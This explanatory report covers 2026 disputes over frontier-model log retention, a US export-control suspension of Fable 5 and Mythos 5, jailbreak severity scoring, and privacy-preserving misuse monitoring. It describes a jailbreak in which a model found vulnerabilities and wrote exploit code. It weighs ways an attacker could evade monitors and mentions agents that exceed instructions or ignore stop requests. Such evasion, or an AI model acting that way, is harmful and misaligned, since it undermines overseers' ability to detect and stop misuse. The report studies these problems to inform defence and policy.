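AWS stores the data in the region that processes the request. If a customer allows AWS to send requests to other regions, the logs may be stored there too.

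Google Cloud keeps its logs in the region the customer selected, but does not encrypt them with the customer's keys. Automated tools from Google and the model's developer examine the logs, and authorized Google employees may read flagged prompts. Before each project can use the models, someone with authority to bind the customer must accept an addendum. Google's documentation requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, so it isn't entirely clear what Anthropic receives.

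On Microsoft Foundry, retention applies to a whole Azure subscription, the account unit under which Microsoft bills a customer. A company with ZDR needs a second subscription to use Fable 5. Anthropic's instructions don't specify where Microsoft keeps the data.

### Confidential work in law, health and finance

Lutkus objected that lawyers must protect privileged communications with their clients, and that the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1 expects them to understand the risks of the technology they use. He thought many organisations had used Fable 5 wrongly believing that ZDR still applied. This probably did not happen often, since according to the documentation he quotes, the server rejects requests made under ZDR. The more realistic danger is that a developer turns on retention for a project and a colleague later uses that project for privileged documents.

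Health organisations had a contractual problem because HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires them to have a business associate agreement with suppliers that handle patient data. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and asked whether Anthropic would offer one through Bedrock. AWS later decided to retain the data itself, which removed most of this problem. By November, Anthropic's terms also specified which configurations its own customers could use with Covered Models under such an agreement.

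Banks objected to giving another company custody of their data. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, the chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, stressed that the bank keeps custody under the later arrangement. Customers told Anthropic that adding a supplier with access to data means notifying their own customers and updating contracts. Some must also follow rules on who may see legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports. Using an approved reviewer at Anthropic doesn't satisfy these rules, even if the company carefully records the reviewer's actions.

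The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows suppliers to store personal data under suitable contracts and with a legal basis, though preparing these takes work. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was therefore too broad in reporting that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks, including the GDPR. A German user wrote on Reddit that the retention rule would be a "deal breaker".

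On 10 June, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. According to Windows Central, Microsoft feared that flagged material could expose customer data and corporate details to a rival. Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to its own customers through Foundry at the time.

Anthropic first told these customers that they could keep using older models with ZDR. This left them with weaker models for their most sensitive work, and it didn't protect them from their suppliers' choices. Forrester pointed out that any software vendor could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the change.

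### Breaches

Stored prompts can be stolen, and under the 30-day rule a company that sends 2,000 a day has about 60,000 on file at any time. The Hacker News commenter who objected to "almost all cases" also pointed out that a programming agent's traffic can amount to a company's entire codebase. Mythos 5 traffic may be even more attractive to a thief, because its users ask it to find flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

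Anthropic replies that it has a documented security programme, tests it regularly and notifies customers of breaches as their contracts require. Automatic deletion also limits how much a thief could take at once. These are reasonable protections, but ZDR is a simpler one because a thief can't take prompts that the developer never stored.

### Courts and governments

Anthropic can't guarantee deletion after 30 days because it makes an exception for legal duties. OpenAI came under such a duty in May 2025, when a federal magistrate judge ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order was issued in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. It covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, and it also applied to ordinary API customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended in late September.

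OpenAI said it had never stored data from API customers with ZDR, so the order did not affect them. A similar order against Anthropic could require it to preserve a Fable customer's prompts from the previous month and everything the customer sent afterwards, even if the customer had no connection with the lawsuit.

Farris raised a related concern for European companies. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Anthropic says on its transparency page that it handles government and law enforcement requests lawfully while protecting users' privacy, and it publishes reports on them. This gives some reassurance about careless disclosure, but Anthropic can't promise to refuse a valid order. AWS's decision to keep the logs doesn't remove the concern, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American companies too.

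Forrester also suggested that the 30-day period "lines up" with a White House executive order on sharing frontier models with the government before release, and that safety monitoring might therefore lead to government visibility. The connection is weak, because the order's framework concerns access to models rather than to customers' prompts, and Anthropic already kept ordinary API data for 30 days.

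## June and July 2026: governments decide who may use a model

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own trusted users. On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order that offered the US government a role in choosing them. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and work with officials to select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Covered frontier models are a separate category from Anthropic's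 Covered Models.

The order does not authorize a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. A draft had given the government 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

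The government was already testing models before release. By May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 assessments. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all five major US developers had by then agreed to give CAISI early access, though the centre had no permanent legal basis. Those agreements let officials examine a model, and the order also gave the government a say in who else could use it.

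### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

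Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that a company might also need to control indirect use, for instance when a foreign contractor used an internal tool that passed requests to Fable 5. Vetting the company that holds the account, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, doesn't establish the nationality of everyone who uses the model through that account.

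The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts of the next few days differ. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, says the authorities had raised no objections when Anthropic told them of the planned release.

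### Is using a model an export?

The legal basis was also unusual. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but it restricted people from every foreign country, except lawful US residents, and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

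Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that technology is not released just because someone could potentially access it.

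The government could reply that answers can reveal the technology, because a foreign developer might collect enough of them to train a copy by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from object code with much effort, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison is a persuasive reason not to treat every answer from Fable 5 as a deemed export just because distillation is possible.

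Loveless (2026), an export attorney, made the opposite case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good reason to control the export of a model's weights, but it doesn't settle whether answering a prompt exports anything.

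A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the directive on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Weaker models and a new classifier

Anthropic repeated the work in the Amazon report with other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only its safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless.

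The company ran these tests itself, but an outside expert agreed with the conclusion. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also present. The tests show that the answers in the report were not especially dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique, which might also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such ability, but the comparison with weaker models can't prove this.

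Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reported that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company said Fable 5 may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It acknowledged that the classifier produces more false positives but did not say how many.

Blocking achieves very little for the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, since the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could identify them too. The classifier is useful only if someone tries the technique on problems that Opus 4.8 can't solve, but programmers lose Fable 5's help whenever the classifier wrongly flags their work.

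Anthropic also wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The praise for the old safeguards is surprising, because CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered Anthropic to restrict the model. But the wording comes from Anthropic, which gave no test scores and had an interest in reporting a favourable view.

### The return of the two models

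On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring the model with fewer safeguards first makes more sense if the government was mainly concerned about who used the models than if it was concerned about missing safeguards. Officials could examine a short list of American organisations, whereas Fable 5 had been open to the public.

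The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day for users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic said it would return to the cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Project Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access to it after the legal order ended.

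On the day the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. It also committed to reporting significant jailbreaks quickly and sharing its reports on misuse before publication. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. Because of the timing, outsiders can't easily tell how far Anthropic was acting under pressure.

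### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The dispute had dragged on partly because neither side had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. The draft has four criteria:

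| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

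The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 for a finding of no concern to CJS-4 for a critical one. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had made a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

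On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon case would also score CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. The technique worked on several vulnerabilities, which might have earned points for breadth, but breadth and the other two criteria count only if the capability gain is above zero. It would be above zero if someone showed that the technique could make Fable 5 find a flaw that other models can't. The government and Anthropic could therefore use the same scale and still disagree, if one scored the answers in the report and the other scored what the technique might achieve elsewhere.

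Because the baseline is what public models can already do, a jailbreak's score can fall as those models improve, even if it remains just as useful to an attacker. If several developers release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can cite the others' models and score its own jailbreaks at zero. The baseline is a reasonable one for deciding whether to withdraw a single model, because attackers would use another, but a poor one for judging whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

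CNAS published a different set of proposed criteria four days before Anthropic announced its own. One criterion, "depth", concerns whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS wanted CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry. The developer of the model in question would then no longer choose the baseline for comparison.

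Neither proposal seems to have become a standard. In August, Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers still disputed how severe findings were and set their own timetables for fixing them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies. In late November, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft, and there is no sign that another developer or a government had formally adopted it.

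### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. During the preview, the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had pressed for the gradual release. After OpenAI shared its plan with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman and warned the company not to proceed without approval from more agencies.

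The preview began on 26 June. About 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the new series. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and repair vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The company still considered a gradual release sensible because the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially when combined with other tools.

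The restriction was broader than OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, which limited unverified users only on some security tasks. During the preview, a company that the government had not approved couldn't use Sol even to summarise a document. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

No law required the preview, and the voluntary framework in the June order didn't exist yet. OpenAI called it a short-term step and said it did not want this kind of process to become the default. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Altman calling extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but adding, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

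### Should the state have a say?

A strong reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone is that the developer earns money from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if attackers misuse the model. The government may also have secret information about who is planning attacks and which systems are vulnerable. It can compare models from rival companies, as CNAS recommended, and it can choose partners based on public benefit rather than their value as customers. The Business Software Alliance, which represents major software and AI developers, welcomed the order's voluntary, gradual approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

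Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objects to the way the government used its power in June, and wants a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. It also argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

The treatment of GPT-5.5 supports that argument. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April, and the US government did not use export controls against OpenAI. The comparison isn't perfect, because Fable 5 is built on a more capable model. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, so Fable 5's safeguards had weaknesses beyond those in the Amazon report. But the government never published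 a standard explaining why it treated the two models differently. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim's criticism that the directive was not based on a formal testing process or agreed thresholds.

Without such a standard, officials can favour companies they like. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, described the GPT-5.6 preview as "No law. No process. No oversight." When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was already one of them. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military uses of Claude, and Anthropic had sued. This doesn't show that the dispute caused the June directive,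 but outsiders couldn't rule it out because the directive came in a secret letter that stated no evidence.

Critics also feared that voluntary review would become informal licensing. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that developers might feel compelled to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. OpenAI had another reason to agree, having just seen the government force a competitor's flagship model offline. An informal request can also be harder to challenge than an order. OpenAI received a request and a phone call, while the letter Anthropic received cited regulations that lawyers could examine and a customer could contest in court.

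Delay can also harm security. OpenAI worried that government approval would keep new tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners. Stamos thought the action against Fable 5 would help China compete with the United States. A 13-day delay probably has little effect on that competition, but companies may find it hard to rely on an American model if they can't predict the next delay.

### A framework that nobody can read

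In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed three open questions: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether taking part was truly voluntary. The administration finished the framework by 3 August, roughly when the order's 60 days ran out (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House still had not released the contents on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there is no clear evidence that it did so between then and December.

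The known rules in December 2026 are mostly those in the June order. Developers may offer a model for review but don't have to, and the order itself creates no licensing power. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 no longer apply. But the government did not need the order to impose them, so voluntary review under the order does not rule out another letter like the one Anthropic received.

Secrecy also favors large developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. Large developers can plan releases around the review and ask officials what they expect, but a small developer may not know whether its model qualifies, and it can't withdraw published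 weights if the government objects.

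## August to December 2026: monitoring when the customer holds the logs

On 19 August 2026, about ten weeks after Anthropic made 30-day retention a condition of using Fable 5, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, another way to look for misuse spread over many requests. Software compares a customer's requests over time, but OpenAI's staff can't read them. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Under both, customers can keep prompts and outputs in storage they control, and the developer receives only a short alert when the software finds something suspicious.

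OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for the same customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a risk report from a week before OpenAI's preview, in which Anthropic wrote that its retention rule could damage its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported that same month that Anthropic was already developing its own system, so Anthropic didn't simply copy OpenAI.

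### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already ran automated checks on customers with zero data retention (ZDR), but these examined each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the new system looks for patterns across related interactions, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, and threats disguised as routine research. The system also looks for agents that go wrong by themselves, such as one that carries on after the user has told it to stop.

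Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Together, the two conversations might show that the person is preparing an attack.

For ZDR customers, prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In either case, OpenAI's automated systems analyse the content. OpenAI says the systems then discard it and keep only narrowly defined signals about any abuse they detect.

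OpenAI learns the category and severity of the suspected activity from the signal, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the content even then. The one stated exception is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

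A signal of this kind gives away very little. Suppose there are ten categories and four levels of severity. The signal can then take 40 forms, which amounts to:

log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits

That is less information than a computer normally uses to store one letter. Such a small alert protects the customer's secrets well but gives OpenAI very little evidence about whether it is correct. For example, an authorised security test and a real break-in could both produce "cyber, severe".

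The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had given few details, including about how it would handle false positives. Customers can investigate an alert in their own records and appeal by sharing the relevant content with OpenAI. A law firm that OpenAI wrongly suspended might therefore have to show OpenAI a client's documents or remain suspended.

### Trusting the software that reads the text

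As with the customer-managed keys available under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the customer's keys protect the stored copy from people but not from the monitoring software. The customer still has to trust that the software sends OpenAI only the category and severity.

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, who thought the design was entirely feasible and that the hard part was verifying it.

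Confidential computing is one possible way to verify the software. A processor runs the program in an isolated area that the machine's operator can't look into. Before the customer releases its key, the processor sends a signed fingerprint of the program, a step called remote attestation. The customer checks whether this matches the fingerprint of a version that it, or someone it trusts, has inspected. If OpenAI had secretly added code that copied the prompts out, the fingerprints wouldn't match.

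Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a company's policy alone and are easier to audit. He also lists problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are especially difficult for a safety monitor because the developer wants to change it as soon as a new attack appears, and every change produces a new fingerprint that someone has to approve.

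OpenAI didn't say in its August announcement whether Private Safety Processing uses confidential computing. It promised a technical white paper for September but seems not to have published one by December. Without it, outsiders can't check the claim that the software finds patterns in text that nobody at OpenAI can read.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers. Eight of them, members of a banking-security group, helped define who holds the data and the keys, and when a person may look at the data. Help Net Security pointed out that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers and did not represent the whole market.

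EFS stores prompts and outputs in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies after the transfer. Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company that chooses only the storage may still be subject to review by Anthropic's staff.

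Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, in which new requests replace the oldest ones. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. They can also catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

In September, Anthropic did not say how long the window was. The length matters because an attacker could hide by leaving long gaps between steps. The Stack reported at the time that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. In November, however, Metz reported in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers must keep it for 30 days. Jon Turow, who heads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told her that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud service, would do occasional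 15-minute scans of the stored data. EFS therefore changes who holds the logs but keeps the June rule's 30-day period.

When a scan finds a possible threat, the system creates a "Safety Case". According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, it records the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can feed the case into the software it already uses for other alarms, review the transcripts and report back to Anthropic. Anthropic gets an alert and some metadata but can't see the text of the transcripts.

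The customer may not be able to read the stored records either. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's documentation, that the records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. To review a flagged transcript, the team may need its own readable copy of the conversation, which it would have to match to the number in the Safety Case. Anthropic may use this format to keep customers from collecting Claude's reasoning, since a competitor could train a model on it.

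On Anthropic's own platform, EFS applies to requests made through the Messages API, the ordinary way for software to send Claude a prompt. It does not automatically cover files uploaded separately, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents. A company that chose EFS to keep a contract in its own account would therefore have to check how its software sends the contract.

### What it costs the customer

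Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data and for managing the keys. Turow expected the storage fees to be "immaterial", which is plausible for text. If a company sends 2,000 requests a day and each request and its answer take up 100 kilobytes, 30 days of records come to 6 gigabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost 12 cents. A company running thousands of agents might store a thousand times as much, which would still cost only $120 a month.

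Staff are likely to cost much more. Help Net Security warned security chiefs that they now have to handle the queue of alerts. Ten alerts a day, at half an hour each, would take one person five hours. Anthropic hasn't said how many alerts a typical customer should expect. Large banks already employ people to investigate suspicious activity, but a small software company may have nobody to do it.

### Zero data retention in the meantime

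Anthropic's temporary offer of ZDR to eligible customers first covered Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and later added Fable 5.2. It doesn't cover the Mythos models. The offer is meant for customers' own internal applications, but Anthropic says some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic.

The arrangement changes only how data is stored and reviewed. Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, so Anthropic can block a request or act against an account. It can also change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

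For the nearly 12 weeks between the announcement of EFS and its first public version, eligible customers could use Fable without monitoring that compared their requests. Anthropic may have judged the risk small because these were established companies that it had checked. But it had given the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason for monitoring, and checking a company beforehand does little to prevent such theft.

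### The three arrangements compared

The table describes the standard 30-day rule, under which Anthropic or a cloud provider holds the logs, and the two systems in which the customer keeps them.

| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer; OpenAI is developing an option to store it under the customer's keys | The customer, in its own cloud account |
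| Who can read it? | Automated systems and a few approved reviewers | Automated systems and the customer, but not OpenAI's staff | Automated systems; the customer's staff can't read the safety records directly |
| Who receives a flag? | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer gets a Safety Case; Anthropic gets an alert and metadata |
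| Who can act? | Anthropic, after reading the exchange | OpenAI, without reading it, and the customer | The customer; what Anthropic would do by itself is unclear |
| Can anyone see patterns across customers? | Yes, where one company holds several customers' logs | Perhaps, by comparing signals | Perhaps, by comparing alerts |

The last row matters when an attacker uses several companies' accounts. Suppose a thief has keys from 20 firms and sends ten versions of a forbidden prompt through each. Someone who holds all the logs can find 200 similar prompts, but a firm that holds only its own logs can find just ten. The developer could still notice 20 alerts of the same type on one day, but only if ten attempts were enough to trigger an alert at each firm.

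Neither announcement explains whether the software combines data from different customers. OpenAI wants to detect coordination across accounts, but doesn't say whether it means accounts at one company or at several. The software could send fingerprints of prompts to the developer for comparison, as Google may do for one of its models. But OpenAI's promise to keep only narrowly defined signals seems unlikely to allow this.

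The 30-day rule doesn't give a complete view either. By November, Amazon was keeping the logs of Fable customers on Bedrock without sharing them with Anthropic, so the logs of an attacker who used both Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform would already have been split between the two companies.

### A stolen credential

Suppose someone steals the key that an insurer's claims software uses to log in to Claude. The software normally summarises accident reports. One Saturday night, the thief uses Claude to look for flaws in a hospital's network.

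EFS suits this case well because its scans check for stolen credentials, among other things. The alert goes to the insurer, which knows that its claims software has no reason to access a hospital's network. The insurer can cancel the key immediately and has a strong incentive to do so, whereas a reviewer at Anthropic would first have to work out what the insurer normally does.

Private Safety Processing should also catch the theft if the requests form a suspicious pattern, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention stolen credentials. OpenAI has the advantage of being able to act on the signal itself, so it could suspend the account on Saturday night even if nobody at the insurer reads alerts until Monday morning. Under EFS, Anthropic gets an alert at the same time as the customer, but its announcement doesn't say whether it would step in if the customer didn't respond.

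A more skilful thief might also get into the insurer's cloud account and delete the logs or withdraw the encryption keys. The obvious safeguard is to cut off access to the model whenever monitoring fails, but neither company's announcement mentions this.

### A dishonest insider

Suppose an engineer at a bank uses an approved account to prepare an attack on a former employer. The engineer spreads the work over three weeks and presents each part as a routine test of the bank's own systems.

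Either system could connect the requests. The bank could then investigate better than the developer, because it can check whether the engineer had a reason to run such tests, look at other records and speak to the engineer's manager. Banks already monitor their staff for misconduct, so the alert would add to an existing process.

This depends on who receives the alert. If the engineer works in the security team, they may review the case themselves and close it as a false alarm. Anthropic would know that there had been a case and that the bank had called it harmless, but it couldn't check the transcripts. OpenAI would have the category and severity and could suspend the account, though the bank's explanation might persuade it not to.

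The bank can reduce this risk by sending each alert to two departments. Neither announcement requires customers to do so or sets a deadline for reviewing a case.

### A customer that is itself the attacker

The third company is a consultancy with real clients and a clean record. Its owners also sell stolen business secrets, and they use the model to break into their clients' competitors.

EFS handles this case poorly. It sends the Safety Case to the attackers, who learn which transcripts raised suspicion and can change their methods. The attackers then tell Anthropic that the flagged work was an authorised test. Anthropic knows from its own alert that something happened, but it can't read the exchange to check this claim.

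EFS has this weakness because Anthropic built it around the needs of banks and other companies that wanted to keep their data private. It is most useful when the customer is the victim. Anthropic also decides who is eligible, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, where companies request access, says that applying doesn't guarantee it. This check may keep out newly created front companies, but probably not an established firm with criminal owners. The real-time classifiers still apply, but EFS exists because they can't catch everything.

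OpenAI's system also warns the attackers, since the customer receives the full alert. But OpenAI can suspend the consultancy based on the signal and require it to appeal. The owners would then have to show OpenAI the incriminating content, invent a harmless version of it, or give up the account. This power also makes mistakes more harmful to honest customers, because OpenAI would be acting on an alert it can't check.

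The 30-day rule is the best of the three arrangements for this case. An approved reviewer can read the exchanges without telling the customer, compare them with other accounts and ban the firm based on what they show. Gogia said the two companies differed over who holds the evidence. Anthropic's rule gave the developer enough content to investigate, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the vendor to keep the alert. With EFS, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position for customers that qualify.

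### Availability by December 2026

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had already evaluated it privately. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that EFS worked on Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon Web Services, and on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was planned. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays within the provider's environment.

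Early testers of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. The rollout began in September, but *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) suggests that only a small group of companies had it in late November and that OpenAI had given no date for a wider release. OpenAI designed it for business and API customers, so it does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

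On 25 November, OpenAI also began testing Private Inference with a few customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) explains that the feature uses confidential computing to isolate a customer's data while the model is running. Private Inference would hide prompts from OpenAI while the model answers them, in addition to the protection that Private Safety Processing gives during the later search for misuse. OpenAI had not announced a price.

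No one seems to have independently reviewed either monitoring system. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring. These assessments could eventually include Private Safety Processing, but there is no sign that they did by December. Neither company appears to have published how many attacks its system detects, how many of its alerts are false, or how either figure compares with monitoring by a developer that can read the logs.

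## September to December 2026: staged access for the next generation

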